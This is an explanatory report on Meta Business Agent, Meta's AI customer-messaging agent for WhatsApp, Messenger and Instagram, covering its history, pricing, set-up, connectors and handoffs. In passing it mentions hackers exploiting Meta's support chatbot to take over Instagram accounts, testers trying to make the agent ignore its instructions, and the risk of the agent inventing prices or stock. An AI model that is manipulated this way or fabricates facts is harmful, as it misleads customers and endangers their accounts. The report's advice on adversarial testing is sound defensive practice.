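# Meta Business Agent: the AI agents for businesses that Meta announced in London in June 2026, and how it charges for them

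## What did Meta offer businesses before June 2026?

Meta Business Agent is an AI agent that replies to customers for a business in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and can also carry out tasks such as booking an appointment. Meta, the American company that owns the three apps, opened it to businesses worldwide on 3 June 2026 at the London edition of Conversations, its yearly event on business messaging. The agent was free at first, but Meta has since started charging small businesses through its Meta One subscription plans and larger ones by the amount of text the agent processes.

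Companies had been chatting with customers in Meta's apps for years before June 2026. Shoppers ask whether a jacket comes in green or where their parcel is. Businesses reply, and also send order confirmations, bills, one-time passcodes and reminders about abandoned carts. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said there were more than 1 billion active conversations with business accounts every day.

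### The app and the platform

WhatsApp comes in two versions for businesses, and the agent's price depends on which one a business uses. According to Meta's *The Difference Between WhatsApp and WhatsApp for Business*, the WhatsApp Business app is meant for small firms. It is free to download and works much like ordinary WhatsApp, with one phone number, but adds a product catalogue, automatic greetings and other tools for quick replies. The owner or an employee reads the chats on a phone and types the answers.

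Some features of the app cost money. In June 2024, Meta began to offer app users in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Colombia a subscription called Meta Verified, which includes a badge, protection against impersonators and support for more devices (*New Ways for Businesses to Do More with Messaging*). Meta also let businesses in several countries pay to send a marketing message to many customers at once.

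The WhatsApp Business Platform is a set of programming interfaces through which a company's own software sends and receives WhatsApp messages. It has no screen to type on. A bank or an airline can connect its customer database, run several phone numbers and have thousands of employees and bots handle the chats. It needs programmers or a partner firm to do this, and it pays Meta for messages. Meta later priced the agent per token (a word or a piece of one) for businesses on the platform, and sold subscriptions to smaller businesses.

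Messenger has its own programming interface, which businesses cannot use to message a customer's WhatsApp number, according to Meta's *Frequently Asked Questions about WhatsApp for Business*. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta upgraded the interface in July 2025 for promotional messages in 21 countries.

### How Meta earned money from chats

Meta earned money from ads that led customers to chat with businesses and from messages sent during chats. A business can buy a Facebook or Instagram ad with a button that opens a WhatsApp conversation. The business pays for every thousand times the ad is shown, whether or not the chat ends in a sale.

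Meta charges businesses for the messages they send on the WhatsApp Business Platform. Customers pay Meta nothing to write to a business. Meta charged by the conversation until the middle of 2025. Since 1 July 2025 it has charged for each message delivered, according to Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). Some of Meta's explainer pages still describe the older scheme. Paid messaging was small by Meta's standards, with revenue running at just over $2 billion a year at the end of 2025.

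Zuckerberg's reason for adding AI was the cost of labour. On Meta's April 2025 earnings call, he gave the example of Thailand and Vietnam, where labour is cheap and many businesses sell through chat (Meta, 2025). Both countries ranked in Meta's top ten or eleven by revenue, although their economies rank only in the 30s by size. Zuckerberg argued that in richer countries, hiring people to answer every chat costs too much for businesses to sell this way profitably, and that "AI should solve this."

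The explanation is plausible, but two countries are weak evidence for it. Shoppers in Bangkok may like buying by chat more than shoppers in Berlin do, regardless of what a reply costs.

### Messages, windows and tokens

The price of a message on the platform depends on the country of the customer's phone number and the type of message. The examples of these types use an invented shoe shop, Rosa's, and a customer, Ana.

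| Term | Meaning | At Rosa's |
|---|---|---|
| Template message | A preset message of an approved type, which a business may send at any time, including to open a conversation | "Your boots have shipped and will arrive on Friday." |
| Customer service window | The 24 hours after a customer's latest message, in which a business may send free-form replies | Ana writes at 10:00 on Monday, so Rosa's can answer freely until 10:00 on Tuesday. |
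| Service message | A free-form reply from a person or from another company's AI, as opposed to Meta's agent | Rosa types: "Yes, we have two pairs left in a 39." |
| Free entry point window | A period after a customer writes from an ad that opens a WhatsApp chat, in which Meta does not charge for most messages | Ana taps Rosa's ad on Instagram and asks about boots; Rosa's answers, and pays nothing for that reply. |
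| Token | A word or piece of a word, the unit for counting and billing a language model's input and output | "Do you have these in a 39?" comes to roughly eight tokens. |

The window restarts each time the customer writes or calls. If Ana sends a second question at 18:00 on Monday, Rosa's has until 18:00 on Tuesday. After that, the shop can reach Ana only with a template message, and only if she has agreed to hear from it.

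Templates fall into three categories with different prices. The shipping notice in the table is a "utility" message, a reminder that the brown boots are still in Ana's cart is "marketing", and a login code is "authentication". Service messages were free when Meta launched the agent in London and stayed free until the end of September 2026.

The free entry point window links the two sources of income. If a shop pays for an ad and answers a customer the ad brought in within 24 hours, it gets a period of free messaging with that customer. Under the October 2026 rules, this period can last up to seven days.

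Tokens are newer to this business. Meta estimates that one reply from its agent typically uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, though the customer may see only a sentence or two. The count includes everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and before replying for a shop, the model may have to read the owner's instructions, product details and the chat so far.

### From menus to agents

Businesses automated their chats with rule-based chatbots long before language models could do it well. Someone writes a menu and a list of keywords, and the software sends a fixed answer for each menu option or keyword. If Ana types "hours", Rosa's bot sends the opening hours, but if she types "can I come by after work?", the bot shows the menu again because no keyword matches.

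A language-model chatbot writes its answer instead of looking one up. The software gives the model Ana's question and facts about the shop to work from. The chatbot can handle questions the shop didn't foresee, however Ana words them, but nobody at Rosa's reads the answer before she does.

An agent is a language model with access to other software. Suppose Ana wants a fitting on Thursday at five. The model writes a request in a form that the shop's calendar program accepts. The program makes the booking and returns a confirmation, which the model sends to Ana. A chatbot without that access could at best have given her a phone number to call.

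In a July 2026 report on what it calls the agentic economy, Meta (2026) distinguishes chatbots from agents in much the same way. It lists answering common questions, confirming opening hours and checking stock as chatbot tasks, and booking appointments, processing returns and closing sales as agent tasks. The distinction is not exact, since checking stock may also require access to the shop's systems, but a wrong answer about stock is easier to undo than a wrong refund.

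Before the London launch, Meta had spent about two years testing a product built on generative AI, under another name. Some coverage of the launch, including *Meta Challenges OpenAI With Global Launch of AI Business Agents*, contrasted the new agent with rule-based chatbots rather than with this earlier product.

### "Business AI", 2024 to 2026

Meta showed an early form of the product at its Conversations event in São Paulo on 6 June 2024. WhatsApp (2024) announced there that businesses would be able to use AI to answer the questions they receive most often, and Meta (2024) said the AI was still being trained to do this. Meta planned to let owners on the WhatsApp Business app turn on an AI in their customer chats "to provide support and sell", and to offer AI help with making ads and using the app. Tests with selected businesses would begin "soon". Zuckerberg said that any business should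 be able to "quickly stand up an agent", the word Meta later used in the product's name.

Business Today's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg unveils Meta AI expansion* (2024) reported that tests were already running with selected companies in India and Singapore, with Brazil to follow. On its second-quarter 2024 earnings call, Meta (2024) told investors that its "Business AIs" were still in alpha testing, an early stage when developers expect faults. Meta kept the name, as "Business AI" or "Business AIs", until June 2026.

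Accounts of the tests differ on where they took place and when they began. Neowin's *Meta rolls out Meta Business Agent globally on WhatsApp, Instagram, and Messenger* reports a free test starting in October 2024 in India, Mexico and Brazil, and Quartz lists the same three countries. Tech Labari's *Meta's AI Agent is Now Available Globally for WhatsApp Business Users* reports nearly two years of testing in markets such as India and Mexico. But in October 2025 Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, named the Philippines and Mexico as the "initial test markets". The most likely explanation is that Meta ran small trials with hand-picked companies in India and elsewhere from 2024, and that Li meant the first countries where ordinary businesses could join.

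Meta held its Conversations conference in Miami on 1 July 2025, according to iPhone in Canada's *WhatsApp Adds AI Support, Voice Calls and More for Businesses* (2025). Meta promised in *Conversations 2025* (2025) to bring Business AIs to more businesses in Mexico. It was also exploring a version that could recommend products and help with sales on a business's own website, then follow up with the customer in WhatsApp.

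That website version arrived in the autumn. Meta announced Business AI as a product for brands on 2 October, according to *Meta Unveils Business AI Agent to Reinvent Customer Service* (Antara, 2025). It needed no programming, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Meta Debuts Customizable AI Agent to Help Brands Close the Sale*. It answered shoppers' questions about sizes, prices and customer reviews in a company's Meta ads and on its website. The same month, Meta opened Business AI to all eligible businesses on WhatsApp in Mexico and on Messenger in the Philippines, and began letting US merchants add it to their sites.

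In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 28 January 2026, Li said Meta planned to bring its business AIs to more countries that year and extend them beyond answering questions about things like product availability, so that they could also "help people get things done right within WhatsApp."

Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that, by 29 April, small and medium-sized businesses across Latin America and in Indonesia had Business AI on WhatsApp, and businesses in the Asia-Pacific region had it on Messenger. Weekly conversations had grown tenfold since January, to more than 10 million. Zuckerberg still called Business AI "an early version."

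Meta Business Agent is easy to confuse with two similarly named Meta products. Meta AI is the company's general assistant, which anyone can use. The Meta AI business assistant, which Meta began testing in late 2025, helps advertisers with their campaigns and account problems but does not talk to their customers.

On 3 June 2026 Business AI became Meta Business Agent and expanded to Instagram from the two apps where it already ran. Meta wrote in *Conversations 2026* (2026) that more than one million businesses were already using "a Meta Business Agent". Its July report, citing the June announcement, gave the same figure for businesses using "AI-enabled chatbots". The second description fits the history better. GDN Online's *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* also described the million as users of earlier chatbot versions, and as late as January Li had described getting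 things done inside WhatsApp as future work. The figure therefore doesn't show that a million businesses already had AI taking bookings.

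## What did Meta announce in London, and what was free?

On 3 June 2026, Meta opened its agent to businesses of any size and let them start without paying. It also announced a platform for large companies, a way to search for businesses inside WhatsApp and a morning briefing for owners, but most businesses could not use any of these that day.

The conference ran for two days at Central Hall Westminster, according to Meta's developer site. Meta (2026) published the news in a post titled *Be There for Every Customer With Meta Business Agent*.

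| What Meta announced | Status on 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The agent for businesses of all sizes | Live, though perhaps not in every country |
| The agent on Instagram | Live |
| Morning briefing for owners | In test with selected businesses, with a waitlist for others |
| Meta Business Agent Platform | Announced; Meta opened it on 1 July |
| Search for businesses inside WhatsApp | Due "soon" |
| Market research, calendar tools, news of competitors | Planned, with no date |

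### What worked on the first day

Meta said the agent could answer questions about the business, recommend products from the catalogue, book appointments, qualify leads (ask enough questions to find out whether someone is likely to buy), close sales, and pass a chat to an employee when the owner wanted. It also said the agent would reply in the customer's language and the business's tone, and that an owner could have it running within minutes.

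Closing sales is the least certain of the five. The post listed it among the things the agent could already do, but Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, spoke about what Meta wanted. She told the news agency Reuters that "we actually want to take actions now", and gave completing a payment, processing a booking and placing an order as examples. Rosa's could expect the agent to tell Ana about boots on 3 June, but it is less clear whether the agent could also take her payment.

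On Instagram, the agent answers in direct messages, according to Mehta's (2026) TechCrunch article, *Meta's AI agent for WhatsApp Business is now available globally*.

The announcement contained nothing specifically for creators, the people who make a living from their posts and videos. A potter who sells mugs through Instagram messages could use the agent, but on the same terms as any other shop. The closest it came was the briefing test, which included "Instagram Pro" accounts, presumably the professional accounts that both creators and businesses can open. Meta had a separate offer for creators in Meta One, the subscription brand it had launched a week earlier. According to Meta's help page on the plans, creators get more AI-made images and videos and more use of an assistant that analyses how their posts perform, while businesses get more replies from the agent.

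### What was still to come

The morning briefing summarizes the overnight chats and adds observations about them. Rosa might read that nine people wrote after closing time and that four of them asked about the same sandals. Meta first picked a few businesses that used Messenger, Instagram Pro, the WhatsApp Business app or Meta Business Suite, its dashboard for managing business accounts.

Meta planned to extend the same helper to market research, product insights, the owner's calendar and information about competitors. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta agents to "run your whole business"* describes the waitlist as being for these later features. Meta's post mentions the waitlist after both the briefing and the later features, so an owner who joined could not be sure which would arrive first.

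Meta wrote that it was "introducing" the Meta Business Agent Platform, while Mehta wrote that Meta was still building it. Mehta's wording was more accurate, because Meta (2026) dates the launch to 1 July in its pricing notes for developers.

The platform lets larger companies build their own version of the agent and connect it to other software. Meta said it worked with hundreds of systems, including Shopify (online shops), Zendesk (customer service) and Shopee (an online marketplace). Companies would also get controls over what the agent may do and tools to measure its performance. In its June post, Meta promised support for Messenger and Instagram as well as WhatsApp. But according to the developer overview that Meta (2026) updated on 22 July, the agent still answers customers only on WhatsApp, and only phone numbers on the WhatsApp Business Platform are eligible.

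Ana could type "Rosa's" into WhatsApp's search bar and open a chat with the shop, or a friend could send her the shop's number or contact card. Meta presented this as a way to find businesses "powered by a Meta Business Agent", but did not say whether shops without the agent would also appear. If they don't, shops have a reason to turn on the agent besides saving labour, because it lets customers find them. Meta introduced the search features in India in July, together with the agent, according to India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026).

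### Who paid, and when

Meta said in its post that getting started was free and that businesses would get the agent through paid subscriptions "in the coming months". Some of that day's news stories gave a different impression. *Meta offers new AI messaging options for businesses* (Hutchinson, 2026), for example, said in its subheadline that Meta had announced global access "via paid subscriptions".

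Wagner's Bloomberg story, *Meta sells AI agent for businesses in push to monetise service*, went further. It reported that Meta would begin charging "some customers" that same Wednesday, citing a company spokesperson. A day later, Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg unveils AI agent pricing for Meta stock investors* stated as fact that charging had begun on 3 June, but it cited Bloomberg, so it adds no independent evidence.

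According to Meta's pricing notes, the WhatsApp Business Platform, which larger businesses use, had no separate billing category for the agent's replies before 1 July. Every free-form reply counted as a service message, and service messages were free, so no business on the platform could have paid by the token in June. Meta created the category on 1 July and began charging for it at noon Pacific time on 1 August, so businesses that adopted the agent on 1 July had a month of free replies.

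It is less certain whether any small businesses paid for the agent from the first day. Meta One already existed on 3 June, so a few subscribers may have been paying for a plan that included it. This is unlikely, because only a week earlier Meta's head of subscriptions, Helen Ma, had said that the company would sell access to AI agents alongside its subscriptions in the future, according to The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time*. Meta also declined to tell Wagner which subscription tier would include the agent, which suggests that it was not yet billing subscribers for it. The spokesperson most likely meant that the agent had become a paid product and that Meta would start charging for it later.

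The stories described the same two ways of paying, a subscription for small businesses and tokens for large ones, but gave the subscription different names. Mehta reported that Meta would include the agent in some tiers of "WhatsApp Business Premium", while the Miami Herald called the subscription Meta One. Meta's help pages now list the agent under Meta One.

"Free" also applied only to the agent. Rosa's still paid for the Instagram ad that brought Ana in, and larger businesses still paid for template messages. In an example from Meta's pricing notes, a company sends a reminder about an abandoned cart, the agent answers two questions from the customer, an employee deals with an expired card, and the company sends an order confirmation. Under the July rules, Meta charged only for the reminder.

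### Where businesses could get it

Meta said in its post that the agent was now open to businesses of all sizes "globally". WABetaInfo's *Meta introduces AI Business Agent for WhatsApp worldwide* repeated the claim and advised owners who could not find the agent to update their app.

Meta's own product page from the same week, *Grow your business with an AI agent that responds like you*, described more limited availability. It said the agent was available to eligible businesses "in select markets", with more to follow soon. The three satisfied owners quoted on the page all run small businesses in Brazil or Mexico, where Meta had tested the earlier product. Meta may have changed only the name on an old page.

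Later events suggest the caution was at least partly justified. *Meta Brings AI Business Agent to WhatsApp to Power 24/7 Customer Service* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Meta launched the agent in India on 8 July, at its third annual Business Summit in Mumbai. India was one of the first test countries, but the launch there came five weeks after the global one. Either most Indian businesses had to wait until July, or Meta used the summit to present a product that some of them already had. The platform had opened a week before the summit, so the Mumbai launch may have been aimed mainly at larger companies.

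There is better evidence of a staged launch for those larger companies. 360dialog, a firm that connects businesses to the WhatsApp Business Platform, tracked the rollout for its customers, and its *Meta Business Agent Eligibility* reports that Brazil came first and the European Union in mid-July.

Meta's July overview still required a business to be based in a country "authorized for Meta Business Agent", wherever its customers were, but did not name the countries. A company checks whether it qualifies by having its software query Meta about a particular phone number. Meta had earlier published a list of countries and then dropped it, according to 360dialog's *Check eligibility*. 360dialog calls the country rule the most opaque of Meta's conditions, but says the restriction "appears to have been lifted". If that is right, the platform became more or less global some time after mid-July. But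 this is one partner's impression, and Meta has published no list to confirm it.

Meta's July overview also excludes organizations of any size in finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs and matrimony services. For example, a bank can send its customers login codes through the WhatsApp Business Platform, but it cannot have Meta's agent answer their questions there. Meta had earlier listed the sectors it allowed, but it now allows every sector it has not excluded.

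The company must also meet Meta's verification requirements, have an account that Meta has not restricted or banned, and not run a conflicting messaging product on the same number. These rules apply to the platform, but small businesses turn on the agent in the WhatsApp Business app.

### What Meta wanted from the launch

Zuckerberg spoke to the conference by video. In the statement, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Unveils AI-Powered Business Agent to Automate Customer Engagement*, he said he had predicted a couple of years earlier that every business would have an AI agent, just as it has an email address and a website, and that this was happening faster than expected. He said a clothing shop in Birmingham or a bakery in São Paulo could now offer the same personal, always-on service as a major brand.

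Zuckerberg also said that as Meta's models improved, the agent would "eventually help you run your whole business", according to Quartz, which cited The Wall Street Journal. In June, however, the agent's work consisted almost entirely of talking to customers. The one feature that helped the owner directly, the morning briefing, was still being tested.

"This is definitely an enterprise play," Gleit told Reuters, meaning that Meta wanted to sell AI to big companies, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already did. Meta also wanted smaller customers, like the bakery in São Paulo, and had a way of charging each kind.

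Gleit said small businesses mostly ask for "one place that can do all the things". Gleit was working to bring together Meta's several agents, which included tools for its own staff, a support chatbot and the assistant for advertisers that it had launched globally in May. Gleit also acknowledged the risk of letting agents act inside a company's systems, in the same week that hackers used Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts.

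Meta had set up a team called Enterprise Solutions to win large customers, as part of a company-wide reorganisation around AI. PYMNTS's *Meta Embedding Engineers With Customers to Push AI Adoption* describes the plan, based on a memo by Gleit that The Information, a technology news site, reported on 27 May. Product managers lead the work with each customer, data engineers prepare the customer's data for Meta's AI, and software engineers build Meta's tools into the customer's systems. The industry calls such people forward-deployed engineers, and besides writing code, they help customers get past internal disagreements about adopting AI.

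In its post, Meta said businesses could set up the agent in minutes or plug it directly into their existing systems. The existence of the new team suggests that plugging it in was not so simple for a large company. An airline's agent is of little use until someone connects it to the booking system, and the airline may not have the staff to do that. The team's work was initially limited to business agents, but it was also developing AI products that companies could use for other internal work.

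Meta's shares rose more than 3% in morning trading on 3 June, according to Reuters. The rise suggests that investors liked the news, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Some investors had been alarmed in April, when Meta raised its planned spending on AI. Wagner described the agent as an attempt to earn some of that money back, though it had yet to bring in any.

Meta (2026) later announced, in *Launching Meta Enterprise Platform* on 28 September, that it was starting a business of that name to help companies use AI to grow, and that Chirantan "CJ" Desai would join as Chief Enterprise Platform Officer. Meta has also begun to form a sales organisation for small and midsize businesses and to seek partnerships with consulting firms, according to The Information's *Meta Plans Sales Team, Consulting Partnerships to Win Over Big Companies*.

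## How does the agent answer a customer and carry out a task?

Meta uses one name for two products, which differ in what the agent can do. Larger businesses on the Meta Business Agent Platform can connect their own software to the agent so it can place an order or book an appointment. In the WhatsApp Business app, the agent mostly chats with customers, and the owner completes the sale.

### Setting up the agent in the app

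The owner opens the Tools menu of the WhatsApp Business app, selects Meta Business Agent, signs in and taps Confirm. According to Meta's product page, the agent then learns from the shop's past chats, Facebook Page and website. The owner can add a product catalogue, price lists, documents and photos.

Giving the agent past chats is optional, but WABetaInfo reports that without them it may take longer to learn how the business replies. Past chats can also contain information that isn't in the catalogue. If Rosa has told dozens of customers that a certain boot runs small, the agent may learn that from her chats, but it may also learn outdated prices from last winter.

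Rosa then adds instructions on what tone the agent should use, how it should sell and when it should be active. She can add more later in a WhatsApp chat called "Your AI agent", for example by writing that the shop is closed on Monday. In its guide for small businesses, Meta also advises owners to pick popular products for the agent to recommend.

Before the agent goes live, Rosa can chat with it as if she were a customer and rewrite any reply she dislikes. She can keep correcting it afterwards, and when she takes over a real chat, the agent learns from what she writes.

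Rosa also chooses whether the agent answers everyone, only new customers, or only customers who come from ads. WABetaInfo describes three modes that she can switch between from the chat. In "My reply" she writes every reply herself. In "Suggestions" the AI drafts replies and she decides whether to send them. In the third mode the agent replies by itself, so Ana may read an answer before anyone at the shop does.

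Rosa lists topics the agent should hand over to her, and she can step in at any time. According to 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent*, turning on the agent pauses older automatic replies, such as away messages and keyword answers. The agent learns from these replies where it can, and they resume once it leaves a chat.

### Which numbers can use the platform

Larger businesses first check whether their WhatsApp number qualifies. The account must meet the rules on country, verification and excluded fields such as finance and health. According to Meta's overview, the account's profile also needs a valid business category, presumably so that Meta can exclude businesses in those fields.

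Meta allows only one product of this kind per number, and the most likely conflict is with another Meta product. A shop can use the same number in the app and on the platform, but the platform's agent cannot run on that number while the app's agent is still linked to it, according to *Meta Business Agent*, documentation from Zernio, another firm that connects businesses to the platform. Meta's WhatsApp Business Inbox also blocks the agent, even if the company uses the inbox on a different account in the same business portfolio, according to 360dialog's *Known limitations*. A shop that outgrows the app therefore has to disconnect the agent it has trained and probably train the new one from scratch.

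Once a number qualifies, someone at the business accepts Meta's terms. Meta then creates the agent in about a minute, but it doesn't reply to customers until the business turns it on. Partner firms can do nearly all the remaining work through software, but only the business can accept the terms and attach a payment method.

### Giving the platform's agent knowledge and skills

A business on the platform writes down much of what the app's agent would learn from old chats. 360dialog's *3. Configure your Agent* describes four main forms of knowledge.

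A business enters basic facts in six fixed fields: a description of the business, returns, delivery, payment methods, how to buy, and contact details with opening hours. Other information often goes into FAQs, each a question paired with an answer. The agent retrieves each FAQ separately, so an answer like "same as for boots" is useless unless the agent also retrieves the entry about boots. 360dialog advises against adding more than a few hundred FAQs, because a larger number makes it harder for the agent to pick the right one.

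The business can also upload files and list websites for Meta's software to read, but both can fail in ways that are easy to miss. The agent gets an error when it tries to read a table inside a PDF, so it might not be able to use Rosa's size chart until someone retypes the chart as FAQs. Meta's software may also read a website successfully but find nothing it can use.

Skills are written instructions for how the agent should behave. Meta now calls them "agent instructions". Each has a title, a description of when it applies, and the instructions themselves, which can run to 20,000 characters. Rosa's might have one for returns:

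- **When it applies:** the customer wants to return shoes.
- **What to do:** ask for the order number, check that the shoes are unworn, then explain how to send them back. If the customer says the shoes are faulty, hand off.

A skill can specify a whole procedure as well as a tone of voice. 360dialog warns that the agent follows skills literally, and that if two skills are both written to come first, it can send duplicate or inconsistent replies. The business can also list exact phrases that the agent must never use.

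Meta checks every skill automatically. If a skill fails the check, the platform saves it but the agent never applies it, so a business that does not look at the result may think the skill is working. A skill usually fails because it includes a request for sensitive personal data, such as a date of birth or a national ID number.

### Connecting the agent to other software

A connector gives the agent the address of one of the business's systems and a way to log in. Within the connector, the business defines tools that each perform one operation, such as looking up an order. The model uses each tool's description to decide when to use the tool and what information to send. 360dialog reports that vague descriptions are the main reason the agent uses a tool at the wrong time or not at all.

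Tools can look things up and also create, change and delete records, according to 360dialog's *Models*, a technical reference. If a system requires customers to sign in, the platform can store a customer's login and send it with the request. A tool's definition has no setting that requires an employee to approve each use, so a shop that wants a person to check every refund has to build that step into its own software, or write it into a skill and rely on the model to follow it.

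Meta notifies the company's software of each new message and sends it copies of the agent's replies. The company's software can also notify the agent of an event, such as a parcel leaving the warehouse, and the agent can then write to the customer. This works only while the agent is in charge of that conversation.

The agent can reply with pictures, videos, buttons, lists, maps and forms as well as text, following instructions in ordinary language about when to use each. The business can also have it send a follow-up message between five minutes and 24 hours after a customer stops replying.

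### Testing before launch

Programmers can ask the agent test questions without sending a real WhatsApp message. The result includes the reply, any catalogue products mentioned in it, and the reason for any handoff or missing answer. 360dialog's *4. Test your Agent* recommends trying to break the agent with questions it can't answer, attempts to make it ignore its skills, and failures in the connected software.

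The business can then test the agent on live WhatsApp by listing up to 20 phone numbers that are allowed to use it. Rosa might list her own number, her employees' and a few friendly customers'. Everyone else gets the same service as before. The business doesn't need a payment method until it opens the agent to all customers, when Meta starts charging by the token.

### Ana orders a pair of boots

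Suppose Rosa's has moved to the platform and connected its ordering software. The exchange below is invented, but each step uses functions that Meta or its partners have documented.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it may do | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks whether the brown boots come in a 39 | Her message, the chat so far and the relevant skills | Answer, or ask which boots she means | It hands off if it is too unsure |
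| The agent looks up the boots | The product catalogue and the shop's other knowledge | Recommend the boots and give the price | The information is missing or unreadable |
| Ana orders them | The description of the ordering tool, and Ana's details | Send the order to the shop's software | The software rejects the order or takes too long |
| Ana's card turns out to have expired | A notification from the shop's software | Tell Ana that the payment failed | A skill tells it to leave failed payments to a person |
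| An employee takes over | Nothing it can act on | Nothing | It stays silent until the shop hands the chat back |

Ana could also have asked by sending a photo of the boots. The agent can read images, and voice notes if Meta has enabled them for the shop's number. It can't open videos or PDFs from customers, but it detects when an unreadable file arrives and can ask for another format.

The agent can see from the catalogue that Rosa's sells the boots in a 39, but not necessarily whether a pair is still in stock. If the shop updates its catalogue once a week, the last pair may already have been sold. A connector to the stock system would let the agent check current stock. 360dialog's sample skill includes an instruction never to invent prices, stock or policies, which suggests that a business can't assume the agent won't.

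When Ana says she wants the boots, the model chooses the ordering tool and fills in the product, the size and her address. The platform can add her phone number, so the agent doesn't need to ask for it. Rosa's software creates the order and returns an order number, which the agent gives to Ana.

The agent sends Ana a button that opens the shop's payment page. She enters her card details, but the payment fails because the card has expired. Rosa's software notifies the agent, which tells Ana and then hands the conversation to Rosa's staff, because Rosa has written a skill that leaves failed payments to them. Without that skill, the agent might have asked Ana to try another card, which would probably have been good enough.

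The agent also hands the conversation to a person automatically when its confidence is low, the customer asks for a person, or it detects an "integrity violation", presumably a breach of Meta's rules. The shop can't turn this off. It can only choose the handoff message, using either its own, which is the same in every language, or Meta's default, which is translated.

After the handoff, the agent stops answering Ana. An employee can read the whole chat, because the shop's software has received a copy of each message, and can help her pay another way. But if the card fails at 11 p.m. and nobody at Rosa's is working, Ana gets no reply until morning, even though Meta promotes the agent as available around the clock.

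Handing the chat back to the agent has caused problems. On 8 September, Meta was still rejecting the command for passing a chat directly to the agent, according to Zernio's *Set conversation thread control*. By November, 360dialog listed that command as working. But when the agent takes over again, it no longer has the earlier conversation. If Ana asks when "they" will arrive, the agent may not know she means the boots, although a connector could find the order from her phone number.

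### What businesses can control and measure

If the agent gives Ana a strange reply, a programmer at Rosa's can look at the steps behind it. The record shows each call to the model and each use of a tool, with the tool's input and output, the time taken and any error. This can help the programmer tell whether the mistake was in the shop's data or made by the model. For example, if the ordering software wrongly reported the boots as sold out, rewriting a skill won't help.

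The business can also write test conversations with success criteria and have the platform score the agent on them. 360dialog recommends rerunning these tests after every change to the agent.

Other figures show how often each tool fails and how many conversations the agent took part in. The handoff figure counts only the chats waiting for an employee when the business checks, whatever dates it asks about. This helps Rosa's find customers like Ana whom nobody has answered, but it can't show what share of last month's chats the agent handled without help.

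The business can also cap the agent's use over 1, 7, 14 or 30 days, by tokens or by the number of turns the agent takes. According to Zernio, an agent that reaches the cap finishes its turn and leaves the chat to a person until its use falls below the cap again. A cap limits the bill but can leave customers waiting if nobody is on duty. The business can also turn the agent off. If the business turns it back on, the agent answers only new conversations.

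Small businesses get simpler figures in Meta Business Suite. Social Media Today reported in July that these included the number of conversations the agent handled and the number of people who showed they were ready to buy. Neither figure measures sales. A chat that resumes after 24 hours of silence counts as a new conversation, so one customer who takes a week to choose boots can add several to the total.

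### What Meta promised and what the agent can do

The June announcement listed the same abilities for businesses of every size, but later instructions from Meta and its partners show a large difference between the two products.

| Ability | In the WhatsApp Business app | On the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend products | Yes | Yes |
| Qualify leads | Yes, by collecting customers' details | Yes, with a skill |
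| Book appointments | Not mentioned in Meta's guide | Yes, through a connector |
| Place orders | The owner completes the purchase | Yes, through a connector |
| Take payments | The owner completes the purchase | Only with the business's own payment system |

Meta's list in June included closing sales. But in its guide for small businesses, Meta says the agent moves conversations forward "so you can jump in when it's time to close a sale", and describes it passing the chat to a person to complete the purchase. The shop in Birmingham that Zuckerberg mentioned at the launch would still need someone to finish the sales the agent prepares.

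On the platform, an agent can place an order if the company's software accepts one. Payment is less straightforward. Meta gives "confirming a payment" as an example of an event the agent can respond to, but that is different from charging a card. None of the ten kinds of rich message that 360dialog lists is a request for payment, so the likely routes are a link to a payment page, a form inside WhatsApp or a connector to the company's payment system. The agent could therefore complete payments on the platform, as Gleit hoped in June, but the business has to build much of the process.

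The same may be true of the links to Shopify and other systems that Meta advertised in June. 360dialog's instructions cover only connectors that a business defines itself. Ready-made links may exist elsewhere, but a company may have to set up the connection to its shop on its own.

360dialog still described the agent as "in early access" on 10 November, five months after Meta opened it to businesses worldwide. 360dialog's list of limitations also shows that Meta was fixing faults quickly. In October, for instance, Meta replaced most of its unexplained error messages with specific ones.

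### Messenger, Instagram and the model behind the agent

The simpler version of the agent also works on Messenger and Instagram. Wati, which sells WhatsApp software to businesses, counts the Messenger version as a separate product because owners run it from Meta Business Suite and it learns from the business's Facebook Page, past conversations and website. The Star-Telegram reported in April that the earlier Business AI replied on Messenger only when its confidence was high enough, and otherwise notified the business. The agent now hands off conversations on WhatsApp in a similar way.

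The platform's agent, which has connectors and detailed records, answers only on WhatsApp. Meta may be preparing to add other channels, since the possible channels in 360dialog's *Update AI agent settings* include Messenger, Instagram, email, text messages, TikTok and LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan. But this list is weak evidence of a coming product, and WhatsApp is the only possible channel in the platform's usage reports.

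Meta does not appear to have disclosed which model runs the agent. Its overview for developers doesn't name one, and the step-by-step records have no field for a model's name. If Meta replaced the model, a business might notice only because the agent's replies changed. A business therefore has good reason to run a set of test conversations regularly, even when it has changed nothing itself.

### Letting another AI do the set-up

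On 15 September 2026 Meta released a tool that lets AI agents from other companies set up WhatsApp messaging for a business. A developer can tell Claude, ChatGPT, Codex or Cursor what the business needs, and the AI does much of the work. Before this, developers had to move between Meta's developer console, its business dashboard, the documentation and their code editor, according to Ammon News' *Meta now lets AI agents handle the boring parts of WhatsApp Business* (2026).

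The tool, WhatsApp Business Tools MCP, uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. According to a Ukrainian report, *Meta дозволяє агентам штучного інтелекту виконувати нудні частини налаштування WhatsApp Business* (Сизов, 2026), the outside AI can create the business's WhatsApp account, add and verify a phone number, register it for the platform, write or edit template messages, and test messages and notifications. It can also check for problems that used to cause failures without warning, such as a missing payment method.

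The outside AI's tasks in the Ukrainian report are all set-up and maintenance, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta adds simplified third-party AI support to WhatsApp*, could suggest that this AI talks to customers. Rosa's could ask Claude to register its number, then have Meta's agent, another company's AI or an employee answer Ana.

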